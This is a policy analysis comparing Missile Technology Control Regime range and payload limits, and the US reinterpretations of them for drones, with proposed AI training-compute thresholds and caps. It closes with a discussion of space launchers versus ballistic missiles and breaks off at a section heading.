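One was the rule on intentions, which extends the strong presumption of denial to any missile that the buyer means to use for weapons of mass destruction. At a meeting in Rome in April 1992, technical experts worked out criteria for telling a peaceful purchase from a weapons programme, which officials called the "intent test". The rule took effect in January 1993. For example, two armies might order the same rocket, with a range of 100 km. If the exporting government has persuasive information that one of them wants to fill the rockets with nerve gas, it should refuse that order, but it has no reason under the guidelines to refuse the other.

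This rule covers cases that the numerical limits miss, but it requires judging a buyer's purpose, and Speier valued the limits because they avoided that judgment. The rule also reduced the regime's agreement with China, which had promised to follow the earlier guidelines but refused to accept the 1993 version. Ozga notes that some members therefore did not regard China as an adherent.

The other addition, Item 19 of the annex, placed rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km in Category II, whatever their payload. Until then, a complete missile that could carry 300 kg for 1,000 km was not on the list, although many of its parts were. Members approved Item 19 in November 1991 and brought it into force in July 1993, along with an item for the stages and engines of these smaller systems.

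Rocket engines have their own limit, based on total impulse, which is roughly thrust multiplied by burn time. The Category II item covers rocket motors from 841,000 up to 1.1 million newton-seconds, and more powerful ones belong in Category I. The MTCR annex now also lists drones equipped to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, even if they cannot reach 300 km, provided that they can navigate by themselves or fly beyond the operator's sight. This includes crop-dusting drones and would include a drone for spreading a chemical or biological agent.

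Members agreed on all the changes of the early 1990s in about two years. Conditions were favourable because a war had just shown what missiles could do, the 22 governments that met in Oslo in 1992 were mostly Western allies, and the new rules mainly affected buyers outside the group. Members also avoided the most expensive choice, a lower limit, which would have stopped sales they made every year.

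### Missiles built to fit the limits

Several manufacturers, knowing the limits, have offered missiles that fall just short of them. Examples include the M-11 and Russia's Iskander-E, the export version of a longer-range missile. Its makers advertise the Iskander-E with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg.

The best-known case is the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia developed together. For years they gave its range as 290 km. The project depended on transfers from Russia, a member of the regime, to India, which was not yet a member. The missile's warhead weighs only 200 to 300 kg, which suggests that the relevant limit was the one in Item 19, which would have put the BrahMos in Category II at a range of 300 km. India joined the regime in June 2016 and in March 2017 tested a version with a reported range of 450 km.

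India's membership did not change the annex. The guidelines apply to exports to every destination, including other members, and Li argued that the common belief that members are exempt is mistaken. In practice, however, members trust one another more, and Ozga describes transfers between them as resting on confidence in how the recipient will use the goods. India extended the range so soon after joining that the regime's rules, more than engineering, had probably kept it at 290 km.

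A missile designed to stay under the limit can still serve the regime's purpose. If it cannot carry 500 kg to 300 km, the buyer has received a less capable weapon than the seller could have made, which is what the founders wanted. But the seller may have understated the missile's performance, or the buyer may be able to make up the shortfall with a lighter warhead or more fuel. The test of inherent capability is meant to catch such cases, but officials need accurate design data to apply it, and most of these data come from the company that wants to make the sale.

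### A speed limit for drones

Large drones created the opposite problem. They were clearly over the limits, but many officials saw little danger in them. The MTCR handbook describes high-altitude drones that can fly for 24 to 48 hours and weigh up to 12,500 kg at take-off. Meteorologists have used some of them to improve hurricane forecasts.

The United States sought to separate such drones from missiles by adding a speed limit to the range and payload limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) traces the idea to an American white paper at the 2017 plenary. In March 2018 the United States formally proposed that members treat Category I drones below a certain maximum speed as if they were in Category II. Cruise missiles would stay in Category I, and the rules for factories and production technology would not change.

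Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, gives the original threshold as 800 km/h. Exporters and officials would not have needed a new test to measure it, because airworthiness standards already set a speed that an aircraft must never exceed. Ford repeated his 2019 argument that the old limits left the market to less scrupulous sellers. The proposal also fitted the founders' concern with the speed and surprise of missiles, since a slow drone gives the defender more time to notice and shoot it down.

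Speed is also an imperfect measure of danger. Ford wrote that 800 km/h was below the speed of known cruise missiles. But the US government's own handbook, published three years earlier, puts the cruising speed of cruise missiles as low as Mach 0.5, about 610 km/h at sea level, while other drones tend to fly at 360 to 640 km/h. Speed alone cannot separate all cruise missiles from all other drones, so the proposal also needed a definition of a cruise missile.

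Such a definition is also hard to write. The handbook treats reuse as the critical difference, since drones, unlike cruise missiles, are built to come back. But it adds that people have converted drones to carry warheads to a target, which makes them cruise missiles for that flight. The Congressional Research Service reports that two RAND studies, from 2014 and 2018, played down the risk that such conversions would help spread weapons of mass destruction. The service found it unclear whether any country was buying drones for that purpose, or what effect a speed criterion would have on the spread of such weapons.

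American diplomats promoted the proposal for more than two years, at five meetings of technical experts, two plenaries and many bilateral talks. Their concessions included lowering the threshold to 700 km/h, to leave a wider gap below the speed of cruise missiles, and keeping stealthy drones in the stricter category. Many members supported the change, according to Ford, but any of the 35 could block it. He blamed "foot-dragging by some" and said that even one "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could hold up a sensible reform. He named no country, though Russia fits the description best.

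Members could change the rule fairly quickly when there were about 20 of them, but by 2018 it had become very hard to change. In the early 1990s they were choosing stricter rules for other countries. The 2018 proposal would have let members sell more, and those with few large drones to sell had less to gain from it. Membership had also grown to include governments with opposed interests.

### The reinterpretation of 2020

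On 24 July 2020 the United States announced that it would apply the speed limit unilaterally, treating a subset of Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II items. The policy used the original limit of 800 km/h rather than the compromise of 700 km/h. Ford explained that the lower limit was unnecessary because the policy already excluded cruise missiles.

Ford argued that this was consistent with the guidelines because they create a presumption, which evidence can overcome. He compared it to criminal law, in which courts presume that a defendant is innocent but may still convict. Members had come to treat the strong presumption of denial as a ban, which he called a "category mistake".

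Ford also said that officials would still examine every sale separately and consider the buyer's record on nonproliferation. They would refuse to approve the sale of any drone that seemed intended for weapons of mass destruction, and buyers would have to promise not to arm an unarmed drone without American permission. He stressed that the policy did not create a presumption of approval.

Ford is right that the guidelines allow exceptions, but they also provide that governments will approve Category I exports "only on rare occasions". His comparison with criminal law weakens his case, because a court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, while the American policy overcame the presumption of denial for a whole class of drones before anyone had applied to buy one. The policy also removed the requirement for binding undertakings from the buyer's government.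 For Category II, an exporting government needs assurances only where the item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. Ford promised that officials would still demand guarantees and monitor use, but they would do so under American policy, because the regime no longer required it.

The Commerce Department wrote the change into its licensing rules in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it. By then the speed limit had become ordinary American practice, although the annex still did not mention speed.

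### Drones reviewed like fighter aircraft

On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft, even though the regime covers drones and not manned aircraft. It would consider each request case by case, under its general policy on conventional arms sales.

*U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department's official reasons were to make deliveries to foreign partners predictable and to strengthen the position of American companies. The department told Congress that missile export controls had to keep pace with technology, since both allies and adversaries now used drones widely in battle. According to Reuters, the new reading would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. The MQ-9 flies well below 800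 km/h, so the 2020 policy had already made it eligible for more lenient treatment. The 2025 change therefore affected the kind of review more than the technical limit, giving more weight to American relations with the buyer.

An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading supplier of drones "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". China is outside the regime, but Turkey is a member. Turkey's success does not fit Ford's account, in which members lost business because outsiders ignored the rules. Its best-known export, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kg, far too little for Category I. A member could build a large export business by making a smaller drone, without breaking or reinterpreting the limits. That weakens the claim that American companies lost the market because of the limits, though smaller drones do not help a company whose customers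 want larger ones.

Critics of looser drone rules worry mainly about the precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Vann Van Diepen warned in a February 2018 speech, a month before the United States made its formal proposal, that easier rules for drones could later justify easier rules for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, because armies increasingly use those in ordinary warfare too. He was thinking of a decision by the whole regime, which has not happened. But the United States extended its looser approach from drones to missiles on its own in a January 2025 memorandum, and the State Department described the new drone policy as complementing that memorandum.

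Other governments can claim the same discretion, as Van Diepen warned when he criticised that memorandum. The United States had been stricter over the M-11, when it spent three years persuading China that a seller could not interpret the limits for itself. China disputed what the numbers covered, whereas the United States accepted that its drones were over the limits and disputed what restrictions followed from that, but this distinction may not persuade a government that wants to make a sale.

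One point in favour of the 2020 policy is that the United States published its criteria, so other governments could see what it was exempting and object. Other members don't have to do the same. Ford complained that members had said little about when, if ever, they considered the presumption of denial overcome. If other governments are already making similar exemptions, the public may not learn of it for years.

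### The Commerce rule of August 2026

This objection applies less to the most recent change, because it mainly concerns drones below the regime's limits. The law firm Steptoe summarises a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 13 August 2026. Earlier American controls covered most commercial drones that could fly for more than 30 minutes beyond the operator's sight. The new rule raises that threshold to three hours and drops a test of how well a drone handles gusts. Companies can now export drones with less than three hours' endurance and a range below 300 km to most countries without a licence.

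The Commerce Department's reasons resemble those Ford gave for larger drones. Buyers could already get similar products elsewhere, and the old threshold no longer matched commercial technology. Because cheap drones are useful in war, the rule keeps licence requirements for military users in certain countries. It also keeps stricter controls on drones with sensitive thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, which a buyer could remove and use elsewhere.

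The regime's range limit still applies to drones within the new limit on endurance. A drone that flies at 100 km/h for three hours covers 300 km, so a faster one can reach the range limit before it reaches the endurance limit. The missile controls apply to any drone with a range of at least 300 km, whatever its payload. Companies may be able to use a licence exception to send some of these drones to close partners of the United States, but not drones that can carry 500 kg that far.

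## Whether training compute can serve as the equivalent limit

The range and payload limits have lasted because they describe what a dangerous missile can do, officials can calculate them from a design before a sale, and they mean almost the same now as they did in 1987. Training compute is at least as easy to calculate in advance, but it is less closely tied to danger, and the same amount yields a more capable model each year. Most of the comparisons with missiles below are inferences.

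### How closely compute tracks danger

A missile's range and payload physically limit the harm it can do. A rocket that cannot carry a nuclear bomb as far as a city is no nuclear threat to that city. The connection between training compute and danger is statistical. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors when predicting unseen text. Researchers can forecast this improvement fairly well, but they are much worse at forecasting when a model will become capable of a particular task, such as helping someone make a weapon.

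*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example of how abilities can jump as training compute grows. Early versions could hardly add or multiply, but performance rose sharply once training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because testers mark each answer right or wrong, which hides gradual improvement. The article responds that whether an answer is right is often what matters. Under either explanation, a regulator cannot tell from a FLOP count what a model will be able to do.

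Training compute also doesn't measure what kind of data a model learns from. A model trained on genetic sequences may be dangerous even if it is much smaller than a harmless weather model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI allowed for this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The missile regime likewise needed extra rules for chemical and biological warheads.

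The law journal article concludes that a compute threshold should be used to select models for closer examination. A training cap would use the same threshold to decide whether a model may be built at all. An error would then prevent anyone from building a harmless model, rather than just giving its developer some unnecessary paperwork. Category I of the MTCR is almost as strict as a cap, but its range and payload figures have a firmer basis.

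### Counting operations before the run

By the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model with 500 billion parameters trained on about 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

To turn this into chips and days, suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, a round figure chosen for illustration. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose also that the run uses 40 per cent of their capacity. Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

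10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

| Chips | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 |
| 25,000 | 116 |
| 100,000 | 29 |

Developers reserve and budget for chips before starting a run of this size, so they know the approximate total compute beforehand. European rules rely on this. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, even if the model is still being planned.

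An inspector could also set an upper bound on training compute without knowing anything about the model. Ten thousand of these chips running at full speed for 30 days cannot perform more than about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, regardless of their declared use. A licensing officer assessing a missile needs to know much more about its design.

Governments would still have to agree on which computation to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no accepted standard. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. The EU AI Act also counts later training and the generation of synthetic data, training material produced by other models. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on later training and 10²⁵ on synthetic data. The total under the European method is 1.05 × 10²⁶,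 which would exceed a limit of 10²⁶, while pre-training alone would fall below it. MTCR members settled a similar question about payload in the regime's annex.

A developer might also try to hide a large run by spreading it over many small clusters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats this distributed training as one of the main ways to evade a cap. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller ones, which would be more intrusive.

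### The falling cost of a capability

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 and, at that rate, would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The cost falls even faster, because a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year.

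The threefold rate comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of capability, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. On this scale, better methods add about 0.297 units a year if compute stays fixed, while each unit of the natural logarithm of compute adds 0.168. A year of better methods is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by:

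exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The rate is about 9× per year among the most efficient models, with estimates from 3× to 40×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher range, 16× to 60×, for how fast later models caught up with capabilities earlier models had reached. It identified the models that set a new record for the least compute needed to reach a given score, and measured how fast the record fell between 2023 and 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique revised in February 2026, collects three lower estimates of roughly 3× to 4×, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

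*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the most useful single estimate. It reviews the other estimates and includes training after the first phase. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers seldom publish how much compute they used, and because the statistical models rest on doubtful assumptions, such as that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. According to one critic, correcting that assumption could reduce the growth rate in one of the studies by a factor of up to nine.

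The next table applies this range to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. It uses the same imaginary chips as before and a training time of 116 days, which is how long 25,000 of them would need to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed for a 116-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6,250 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,780 |
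| 10-fold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 250 |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 10 |

A government could probably find 6,250 chips in one place but would have much more trouble finding ten. Barnett thinks controls based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Nothing comparable has happened to the missile limits. A state's first nuclear warhead is still likely to be heavy, and Seoul is still about 195 km from Pyongyang. Improvements in rockets do not weaken the limits, because the limits measure what a rocket can do. If better engines let a smaller rocket carry 500 kg over 300 km, the smaller rocket is in Category I too. Compute measures what goes into a model, so the equivalent in rocketry would be a limit on propellant, which would loosen each time someone designed a more efficient engine.

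Governments would have to lower a compute cap about tenfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, to keep developers from reaching the same capability while staying under it. If governments reviewed the cap once a year, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests as a minimum, it could be ten times too high by the next review. Choosing the new cap would also be hard, because the evidence is compatible with anything from halving it to dividing it by fifty.

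Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad capability tests to guide the revisions. Regulators would adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, and would keep a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This would tie the threshold to what models can do, as the missile limits are tied to performance. But regulators would learn that a cap was too loose only after someone had trained a model that reached the score with less compute, so the safety margin would have to be wide enough to cover at least one such model.

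Barnett concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on AI research itself, aimed at work that increases general capabilities or makes distributed training easier. The MTCR does not restrict its members' efforts to improve their own rockets.

A cap may lose its effect more slowly than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and to a better balance between parameters and data. Both changes help large models more than small ones. In the study's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress comes from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale, a cap that stopped the growth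 in scale would also stop part of the progress.

That would help a cap considerably, but the evidence for it is limited. Epoch AI points out that the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. It also observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, and better data would still be available under a cap. If AI systems take over more of the research, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns, the compute needed for a given capability could fall faster than it has so far.

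### Capability that the count misses

Some methods add capability without adding much to the official compute count. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early demonstration that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. Counts of training compute usually include only the small model's share. A cap would prevent developers from training new, larger teachers, but they could still distil existing ones.

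Developers also train models further after the first phase. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a single method of this kind usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Regulators have tried to decide when later training by someone else creates a new model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the European test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both rules measure extra compute, so neither would catch a method that used little compute but greatly improved the model.

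A third source of capability is the computing done when a model is used. "Reasoning" models work through a problem before they answer, and they do better if they run longer. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the first such models gained as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. If so, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could match an older kind of model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ and stay well under a threshold of 10²⁶. Barnett thinks this may force governments to monitor the use of models as well as their training. But if dangerous results needed a great deal of computing, they might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watched.

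This resembles the trade-off between range and payload, which MTCR officials handle by calculating a missile's range with exactly 500 kg on board. But no agreed equation converts computing at the time of use into training compute. To test an AI model's inherent capability, an official would have to estimate what it could do after further training with the best known methods, and with as much computing at the time of use as a determined user could afford. New research could change that estimate from one month to the next even if the model stayed the same, whereas it would not change the range of a missile already in storage.

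### Existing thresholds and who can change them

| Rule | Threshold | Status | What crossing it triggers | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Public reports on each model; a safety framework if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | State legislature |
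| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | State legislature |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government | Commerce Secretary, while it applied |

The European threshold is the lowest of the general ones and the most flexible. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as models above it. It can amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

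The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) bases developers' duties on both training compute and annual revenue. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, a developer that passes only the compute threshold must publish a high-level report on its model, while one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on changing which companies the law covers. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

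New York adopted the same two thresholds in the final version of its act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that a new state office will write detailed regulations and, from January 2028, may recommend changes to the act. By then, on Epoch AI's central estimate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2026 would take between 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

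Growth in training compute also creates pressure to raise a fixed threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. As ordinary training runs grow, a reporting law covers more companies, and they have reason to ask for a higher threshold. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold. American officials responded to similar growth in the drone market by relaxing their controls. A regulator who responded by raising a compute threshold would relieve the companies that complained but miss more of the dangerous models.

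Proposals for a cap have to solve this problem between governments. Barnett describes a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under which states would back up their ban by moving all large clusters into monitored data centres, tracking new chips and restricting research that might weaken the ban, but could keep using existing models. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise their global threshold quickly, and they cite the Commission's delegated acts as a precedent. But the Commission uses its power over companies, whereas under a treaty governments would be giving someone the power to tighten a limit on themselves.

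The MTCR changes its annex only by consensus, and a training compute cap that worked the same way would be much more fragile. When MTCR members could not agree on the American drone proposal, the strict rule stayed in place. If parties to a training cap could not agree, the cap would also stay the same, but it would permit more capable models every month. A government that wanted the cap to fail would only have to keep refusing to lower it. The agreement could instead include a schedule of reductions that only consensus could stop. Since nobody knows whether the right rate is twofold or fiftyfold, the schedule would need a large margin for error and some way to correct it.

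### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that combined a compute threshold with controls much like those on missiles. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. It required a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A closed model is one whose developer has not published its weights. The bureau called compute a reasonable proxy for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Officials would start from a presumption of denial for most destinations, but companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could use an exception if they met security conditions.

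The rule did not limit training within the United States, and it let foreign customers keep using American models over the internet. Like the MTCR, it controlled exports, and its severity had a similar justification, since thieves or smugglers who obtained a model's weights once could copy them indefinitely.

The bureau chose 10²⁶ partly because weaker models were already in use around the world, so controlling them would have achieved little. The same reasoning led it to exempt open-weight models. It knew of none above 10²⁶ at the time, and it judged that their benefits to researchers, small companies and people testing AI safety outweighed the risks. It then had to decide what to do if someone published a very powerful model, because controlling weaker closed models would then achieve little.

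Its solution was to let the limit rise as open-weight models improved. A closed model would need no licence if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. Suppose that matching the best open-weight model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without a licence, but would need one for a closed model trained with 4 × 10²⁶. If another developer then released an open-weight model that would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the company could export both of its models without a licence.

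The number in this rule therefore depended on a judgement about capability. Officials would have compared models by their combined results on widely used tests, and the compute needed to match a given result depends on who trains the model and how well. The bureau assigned the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to judge which open model was best, although companies could also classify their own models. It also let anyone train a published model further without making the result subject to controls, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the figure for matching the best open model, whichever was higher. In the example above, this allowance would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

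*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a critique of the rule, objects that the exemption left most open AI development outside the controls, which then covered only a narrow class of models. The objection is fair, and the class would have become narrower whenever open models came closer to the best closed ones. Any developer, including one in a country the rule was meant to restrain, could have raised the American limit by publishing a strong model. Still, the bureau was consistent, because withholding a product does little good if the buyer can download something better. This is a stronger form of Ford's argument about drones.

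The rule was never fully applied. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that the under secretary in charge told officials not to enforce it. Formal repeal has been slower. After saying that it meant to rescind parts of the framework, the bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau withdrew the text in March.

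Even if the government had enforced it, the moving limit would have been a poor model for a training cap. An export limit can reasonably rise as foreign buyers gain access to better products. If a training cap rose this way, one developer who broke it and published the resulting model would make it legal for everyone else to train models just as powerful. Publication would be a reason to tighten the cap, because other developers could improve the published model or use it to train their own with far less compute than the original run took.

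## Civilian space launch and the problem of identical technology

A limit on range and payload, or on compute, applies to civilian projects as well as military ones. The founders of the MTCR accepted this for rockets because a country that can put a large satellite into orbit has most of what it needs for a long-range missile. They also promised not to impede peaceful space programmes. Members have tried to respect both the limit and the promise by refusing some launcher projects, helping others and supervising a few. Governments that capped AI training would face a harder problem, since one large training run produces a general model that both civilians and soldiers can use.

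### What launchers and missiles have in common

Space launchers and long-range ballistic missiles both have stages that burn in turn and fall away. Both need light tanks or casings that withstand high pressure, a way to steer the exhaust, mechanisms that separate the stages cleanly, and a guidance set that measures the rocket's motion and corrects its course. Engineers who can build and test these parts for a launcher can use the same skills on a missile.

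Thomas Mahnken and Janne Nolan describe the work left to turn a space launcher into a missile in a chapter of *Space Power Interests* (Hayes, 1996). Engineers replace the satellite with a warhead of roughly 500 to 1,000 kg and enclose it in a re-entry vehicle. A simple heat shield of fibre and resin adds only 34 to 45 kg, and designs are available in the open literature. Most launchers can already steer accurately enough to hit a city. Mahnken and Nolan conclude that a state with its own launcher could convert it "fairly rapidly and without enormous effort". The difficult part is making a nuclear warhead small enough to fit.

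Satellite launchers and long-range missiles fly differently. A satellite in low orbit has to travel horizontally at about 7.8 km per second. A missile with a range of 10,000 km needs slightly less speed and climbs more steeply, carrying its warhead more than 1,000 km up before it falls. Missiles also have to be ready at short notice, so armies prefer solid propellant or liquids that can stay in the tank. Many launchers use liquid oxygen or hydrogen, which boil away unless crews keep them extremely cold.

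| Feature | Satellite launcher | Long-range missile | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and engines | Light and powerful | The same | Almost no difference |
| Guidance | Steers into an orbit | Steers to a target | Very little, since the main change is in software |
| Payload | Satellite | Warhead in a re-entry vehicle | Whether it stays in orbit or comes down |
| Flight path | Levels off | Climbs steeply and falls back | Radar and satellites can track it |
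| Propellant | Often very cold liquids | Solid or storable liquid | Fuelling equipment at the launch site |
| Readiness | Days or weeks at a fixed pad | Minutes, often from a silo or truck | Bases, crews and practice launches |

Peter Zimmerman, another contributor to Hayes's volume, found no insurmountable technical barrier to telling peaceful launches from military tests. But watching a flight shows only what that rocket did, and an exporting government has to decide years earlier, when it can see little more than components and the buyer's assurances. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (1993), an American research group, argued that launcher and missile production lines were virtually identical and that a state could reprogramme a launcher for an attack "in a matter of hours". Even if outsiders noticed the change, they would have no time to prevent the attack.

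Readiness is a better guide, because a state cannot easily hide the bases and training that a large missile force needs. It is less useful for judging a state that wants only a few missiles to threaten its neighbours' cities. Mahnken and Nolan thought several liquid-fuelled missiles might be enough for some governments.

### A promise that exempts almost nothing

The MTCR guidelines are "not designed to impede national space programs" or cooperation in them, as long as such programmes "could not contribute" to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. Almost any space launcher could contribute to such a system, and under the guidelines governments should restrain Category I exports, which include complete launchers, "regardless of their purpose".

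Taken literally, then, the promise protects satellites, ground stations, launch services and small scientific rockets, but not a rocket that can put a useful satellite into orbit. Another provision narrows the promise further by placing any system that contains a Category I item in Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or duplicate the item. A research rocket that carries only 200 kg of instruments would normally fall into Category II, but a Category I stage would move the whole rocket into Category I.

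The controls also apply to parts bought for a space agency. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) notes that the regime has no general exception for space programmes, only limited technical exceptions for specific items.

Some governments have interpreted the promise more generously, judging the buyer's capabilities instead of the rocket's, on the grounds that a launcher cannot deliver a nuclear weapon for a country that has none. Mahnken and Nolan report that France took a similar position in the regime's early years, treating missile technology as nuclear-capable only if the buyer had an active nuclear weapons programme. The United States considered only the rocket's performance.

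In *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (2025), Sean Wilson, who had directed international space policy at the White House, and Clayton Swope call the promise an exemption that Washington generally failed to use. They object that the United States treated space launchers as weapons programmes even in countries that had renounced nuclear weapons and kept their nonproliferation commitments.

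This reading gives the promise some effect, unlike the literal reading, which gives it almost none. But a buyer can hide a weapons programme or start one after it has the rocket. Each member makes its own licensing decisions, so no one can settle which reading is correct.

### India, Israel and Brazil

India provides the clearest example of a space launcher that helped produce a missile. In 1980 its SLV-3, which Mahnken and Nolan say was patterned on the American Scout rocket, became the first Indian rocket to put a satellite into orbit. In 1989 India tested the Agni, an intermediate-range missile with a first stage derived from the SLV-3. The two projects also shared people, including A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who directed the SLV-3 before he took charge of India's missile programme.

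India may not have planned this from the beginning. The strategist K. Subrahmanyam wrote after the test that the Agni's "role as a weapon is the least of its roles", and presented it as a symbol of self-reliance. But whatever India's original motive, a government that had helped with the SLV-3 for entirely peaceful reasons would still have helped with the Agni. This supports Speier's view that launchers need the same controls as missiles.

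Israel's Shavit launcher, which first put a satellite into orbit in September 1988, is almost certainly an adaptation of the Jericho II ballistic missile. The United States, the Soviet Union and China had also turned missiles into launchers. In such cases, controls on launcher technology cannot prevent the missile from being built, because it already exists. They may still limit its improvement, since satellite launches give engineers more flights to learn from and a peaceful reason for making them.

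Brazil converted its Sonda scientific rockets into artillery rockets and based its planned satellite launcher, the VLS, on the same family. The United States obstructed the launcher because of this history. But Brazil gave up its military missile plans, joined the MTCR and continued with the VLS as a civilian project. The launcher never reached orbit, and an explosion on the launch pad in 2003 killed 21 people. Japan went much further with launchers and has no ballistic missile programme.

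A state with a launcher can therefore build a missile, and the choice to do so is political. Joan Johnson-Freese, also writing in Hayes's volume, thought space cooperation did not add to the risk, because states normally developed rockets on their own and a determined state would get the technology anyway. India's experience only partly supports this. It built the Agni largely by itself, but it also tried to buy an advanced engine and the knowledge to make more of them.

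### The cryogenic engine dispute

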